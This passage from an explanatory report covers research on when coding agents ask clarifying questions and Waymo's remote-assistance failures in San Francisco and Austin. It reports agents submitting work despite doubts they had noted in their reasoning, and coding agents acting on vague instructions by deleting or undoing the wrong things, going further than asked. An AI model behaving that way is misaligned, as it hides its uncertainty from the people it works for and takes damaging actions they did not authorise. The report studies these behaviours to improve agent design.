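The drop in success looks worse than the rate of asking because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about more of the gaps (61%), but this fell to 11% when it could not explore the database before asking. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of these gaps.

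Agents sometimes failed to ask even when they had detected a problem. In 45% of one category of Opus 4.6's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted the work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief without any sign of doubt. Better uncertainty estimates might help the GPT models, while Opus needed to act more reliably on the doubts it already had.

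### How much an answer helps

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, the answers raised the agents' success rate on the vague summaries by up to 74% in relative terms. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 100 larger projects, adapted from freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the projects. The paper measured the value of the client's answers with two of the weaker models.

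| Model | No client | Client answers questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The gains are large, but the agents were instructed to clarify critical details, so the evaluation does not show that they would ask unprompted. Those details included how someone would run the program and what its inputs and outputs should be. The automatic tests depended on these details, so a useful program could probably fail because its output was in the wrong format, whereas a real client might have asked for a change.

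An agent that gets an answer may also fail to use it well. In *SWE-Clar*, the models still misunderstood 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models question simulated users and then write down the requirements. The models that asked most effectively did not always write the best requirements. Conversations with expert users were short and productive, while those with vague users were longer and yielded little.

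### Testing whether a question matters

By the value-of-information rule, an agent should ask only if the answer could change what it does. For code, an agent can check this directly by writing the program both ways. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, built a system that does so:

1. A language model lists possible questions and two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
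3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups reliably give different results.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, and after each reply it decides whether any of the others are still necessary.

Suppose a user wants a list of the ten best-selling products. If two products tie for tenth place, programs that include both will return a different list from programs that include only one, so the system keeps the question about ties. Choosing between a loop and a built-in sorting function doesn't change the output, so the system drops that question.

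Fang and colleagues tried four ways of asking with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | Questions that were needed | Missing details asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Second agent reviews whether to ask (Ask-or-Assume) | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| Ask when sampled programs disagree (ClarifyGPT) | 16.6% | 28.3% |
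| Compare programs under each answer (CONTRA) | 45.4% | 38.0% |

With an ordinary prompt, more than half of the questions were unnecessary, and the models still missed four-fifths of the details. The first figure may be slightly too high, since a sensible question counted as unnecessary if it was not on the benchmark's list. Disagreement between sampled programs worked poorly as a trigger, partly because a bug in one program can also cause disagreement. CONTRA reduces that problem by requiring at least two of the three programs in each group to agree. But it runs six programs for every candidate question, and it does not account for how much a difference matters to the user.

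The second method in the table did better in its original test. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that separating the detection of missing information from coding raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on vague software tasks from 61.2% to 69.4%. The agent also asked fewer questions on simple tasks.

### Acting on vague instructions when mistakes are costly

An agent that followed the value-of-information rule would ask more readily when a mistake could do more damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and an open agent called OpenCode. The agents did routine maintenance, such as deleting an old branch of a project or undoing a release. For each task, Ji and colleagues varied only how clearly the instruction described the action, its target and the possible damage.

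The agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent and model. Vague targets, such as "the old one", caused most of the wrong choices. The agents were almost as willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared live system.

The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, so these rates don't apply to users who approve each action. But many users switch the prompts off too. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750. Leaving the prompts on may not help much. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of them. When a prompt appears before every command, however routine, users can't tell from it which command the agent is unsure of.

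### The threshold implied by a reward

A trained tendency to ask has no threshold that an engineer can read or adjust, but the training reward can imply one. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing detail and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. If the chance that a question is relevant is p, its average reward is

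0.3p − 0.1(1 − p),

which is positive when p exceeds 25%. A further reward at the end, equal to the share of gaps found, favours asking even more. With four gaps, a question about a new one earns another 0.25, and the break-even point falls to about 15%. The model never calculates p, but training pushes it towards asking whenever the chance is higher than that.

Training made the model's questions more relevant and improved its success on new tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

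The penalty of 0.1 is the same for every question, no matter how busy the user is or how serious the mistake. Deng and colleagues instead value questions by information gain, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases its training on measurements of how much each type of information helps an agent succeed. Anthropic does not give the reward it uses for Claude.

### When to ask and when to proceed

An agent can ask fewer needless questions by looking for the answer itself first. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking, then asked only about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 and obtained only slightly more information.

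Usage data suggest a similar division. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An agent that asked about the goal and settled the technical details itself would fit this pattern, but the study did not test whether such an agent performs better.

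Anthropic advises other developers to train models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise problems with people. It argues against rules that require people to approve every action, saying they slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It does not specify how uncertain an agent should be before it stops.

### Mistakes that prompt no question

Some developers add a numerical trigger outside the agent. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a small second model reads the agent's reasoning and code, then estimates whether the code will run without an error, which doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. Deciding whether to run the code based on this estimate reduced the rate of failed runs by 6 to 8 percentage points and the amount of text processed by 14% to 19%.

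Agents are poor at detecting that kind of mistake in finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. An agent that doesn't notice an error has no reason to stop and ask about it. Its next piece of work then builds on the faulty code and fails about twice as often. Cuadron and Gupta also gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests on the same project. With no feedback, the agents completed 51% of the sequences. When the agents were told that a request had failed and given one chance to repair it, they completed 59%.

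## Waymo's cars asking remote staff for confirmation

A coding agent can usually wait for an answer without harming anyone, but a driverless car that stops to wait may block a road. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, send questions to remote staff. In San Francisco in December 2025, too many cars sent questions at once, and in Austin a few weeks later, staff gave the wrong answer to a car's sensible question.

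### How a car asks while it keeps driving

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Remote staff do not watch a car and step in when it gets into trouble. They wait for a car to contact them. In a letter to a US senator, Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, describes the process:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question to a worker who is certified to answer that kind.
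2. The car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes, and it keeps trying to resolve the question itself.
3. If the worker answers first, the software treats the answer as advice, which it can follow or reject.
4. The worker returns to a shared pool and takes the next question, which may come from another car.

The exchange usually takes seconds. The car may ask a simple question, such as whether a passenger has left it dirty, or request a path around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a worker's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Tesla's staff, by contrast, can take over the driving as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's staff can at most prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, and as of February 2026 they had done so only in training.

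Waymo has not published what estimate or threshold prompts a car to ask a question. McNamara writes that a car may ask "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", so low confidence is not the only trigger. Some questions may come from a fixed rule about certain situations, with no calculation of uncertainty.

It is also unclear how often the cars ask. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to answer. McNamara calls the figure a trade secret and adds that it would reveal little, because the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a worker replies. This is a reasonable objection to a raw count. A better measure of dependence would be how often a car stops and cannot continue without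 an answer, and Waymo has released something close to that for one day.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On that day, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go, following a rule Waymo had adopted as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

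A car that asks for this confirmation waits until it gets an answer. The software is still in control, but the decision to move depends on the worker. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gives the times when this became a problem.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
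| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park its cars or return them to depots |
| Next day | Rides resume, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently because they counted each stop as a separate car.

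Some of these cars were stuck in traffic rather than stopped at dark signals. Even counting those stops, Waymo's cars made fewer than one long stop for every four dark signals they crossed. More than 96% of all the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars in 62 cases, and that emergency crews had to move a car themselves in two cases.

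Even a small share of failures did harm. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. This delay held up callers who could have told Waymo which cars to move first.

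### When every car is unsure at once

A system that copes easily on ordinary days can fail in this way. As an invented example, suppose 1,200 cars share 20 remote workers, each car asks one question an hour, and each question takes a worker 30 seconds. The cars send an average of 20 questions a minute, and the workers can answer 40. If the cars ask independently of one another, more than 40 questions will arrive in the same minute only about once a month, and the workers will quickly catch up.

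Then a power cut knocks out the traffic signals around 300 of the cars. Each one reaches a dark signal after every three minutes of driving, asks for confirmation and waits. At first, these cars send 100 questions a minute. The other 900 cars still send 15, and if the workers answer those first, they have time for only 25 from the 300 cars. Each of the 300 therefore gets an answer every 12 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and waits for nine, so about 225 of the 300 are stopped at any moment.

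| Invented response to the power cut | Questions per minute at first | Answers possible per minute | Wait at each question | Cars standing, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 workers, cars ask at every dark signal | 115 | 40 | 9 minutes | 225 |
| 30 workers, cars ask at every dark signal | 115 | 60 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 165 |
| 20 workers, cars ask at one dark signal in five | 35 | 40 | Under a minute | Under 20 |

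Ten extra workers would still leave more than half of the cars stopped. Keeping up with a question at every signal would take 58 workers, nearly three times the usual 20, but those 20 could keep up if the cars asked less often.

Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, because each car's requests might be sensible. Research on when to yield control usually assumes a fixed penalty for each use of the expert, but in a fleet the penalty depends on how many other cars are requesting help. A value-of-information rule could account for this by including the expected wait. A car facing a nine-minute queue would then request confirmation only if crossing without it were worse than waiting at the junction that long.

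In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is somewhat better staffing than the one for every 60 in the example. Whether 70 is enough is unclear without knowing how often requests come in and how long each one takes, and not every worker can answer every kind of question. The staffing figure may also be out of date, since Waymo served six US cities at the time and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that it served 15 by August.

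McNamara expects the staff to grow more slowly than the fleet, because better software keeps reducing the number of requests per mile. That makes sense when the requests are independent of each other. But a company that hires for a falling average has less spare capacity when one event causes hundreds of cars to send requests at once.

### Giving the cars the answer in advance

In the example, all 300 cars are unsure for the same reason. Once one worker has confirmed that the power is out, further confirmations would add little information, although each car still needs to find out whether its own junction is clear. As its main remedy, Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, and cars there receive that information without asking. Waymo expects them to cross dark signals "more decisively" and to send fewer requests.

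This change is probably more effective than hiring, for the reason the table shows, but it removes a check that may sometimes matter. During the power cut, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treated one of those as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people were directing traffic by hand. Hand-directed junctions are therefore a situation in which a more decisive car could go wrong, and they are more common during power cuts, when the cars now ask for confirmation less often. The recall is not evidence that the change caused any mistakes.

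Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This fleet-wide trigger responds to the number of uncertain cars instead of the uncertainty of any one car. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune that the failure was in management, not the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo took about 55 minutes to do so. In the invented example, most of the affected cars would stop within five minutes, so an alert would help only if Waymo acted on it very quickly.

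Zoox, a rival, describes a more direct response in its own letter to Markey. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more of them or makes fewer taxis available. KQED reports that Waymo also improved its staffing for major incidents, but that the company's representative could not tell the city how many people it had added.

Another safeguard is to decide in advance what a vehicle does if no answer comes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that a driverless Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered. Waymo's cars can likewise pull over if they lose their connection to the staff. But during the power cut the connection worked and the answers were late, and some cars stayed where they were. With a time limit, a car could treat a very late answer like a lost connection,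 although in heavy traffic it may have nowhere to pull over.

A worse emergency might also cut every car off from the remote staff. A post from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, considers a power cut that takes down wireless networks too. The same writer had earlier called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. Koopman suggested that an earthquake could stop thousands of cars at once.

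Less dramatic events can also affect many cars at once. On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again. Neither information about power cuts nor an alert that counts only requests about dark signals helps a car in front of deep water.

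### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

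The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did, but nobody crashed.

The system worked as a designer would hope until the helper replied. The car stopped before asking, and it asked about the one fact that determined whether it could go. The error came from the helper, so more questions or a lower threshold for asking would not have helped. Most tests of asking for help leave out such errors because they assume the helper is right.

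The NTSB has not said why the worker answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold licences from there, but this worker was in Michigan. A delay also seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo says the delay from its US centres is typically 150 milliseconds, and the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question.

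#### Why the car did not reject the advice

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies' claim is more convincing when the car can check the advice itself. If a worker suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, for example, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when a car asks for help because its own software can't determine something, such as whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

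The car could still weigh the answer instead of automatically following it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car assigns a 90% probability to the signals being active and that workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still 32%, from odds of 0.9 × 0.05 to 0.1 × 0.95. The car should stay where it is, because waiting delays it by only a minute or two and driving on could kill a child. Workers would have to be right about 99.9% of the time for a single "No" to bring the probability below 1%.

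A "No" from a second worker would reduce the probability from 32% to about 2% if the two workers' mistakes were independent. But a dark or blurred image that misled the first worker would probably mislead the second too. Asking twice would double the load on the staff, so a company could reserve the second check for questions where a wrong answer might be fatal.

Setting such a rule requires knowing how often workers are wrong. McNamara writes that Waymo assesses workers on correctness and speed, and that a worker who makes a mistake must retrain before answering live questions again. But Waymo's letter gives no error rate.

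#### Investigations still open in December 2026

Wrong answers are only one possible cause of the school bus problem. The Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo had recalled its cars to correct a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo had finished the update on 17 November, so the car in Austin should have had it.

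The update does not seem to have ended the problem. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. The agency will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

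The NTSB's findings are also still preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB's recommendations will not be binding. Until one of the two agencies reports, people outside Waymo can't tell how many incidents followed a wrong answer from remote staff and how many came from the software alone.
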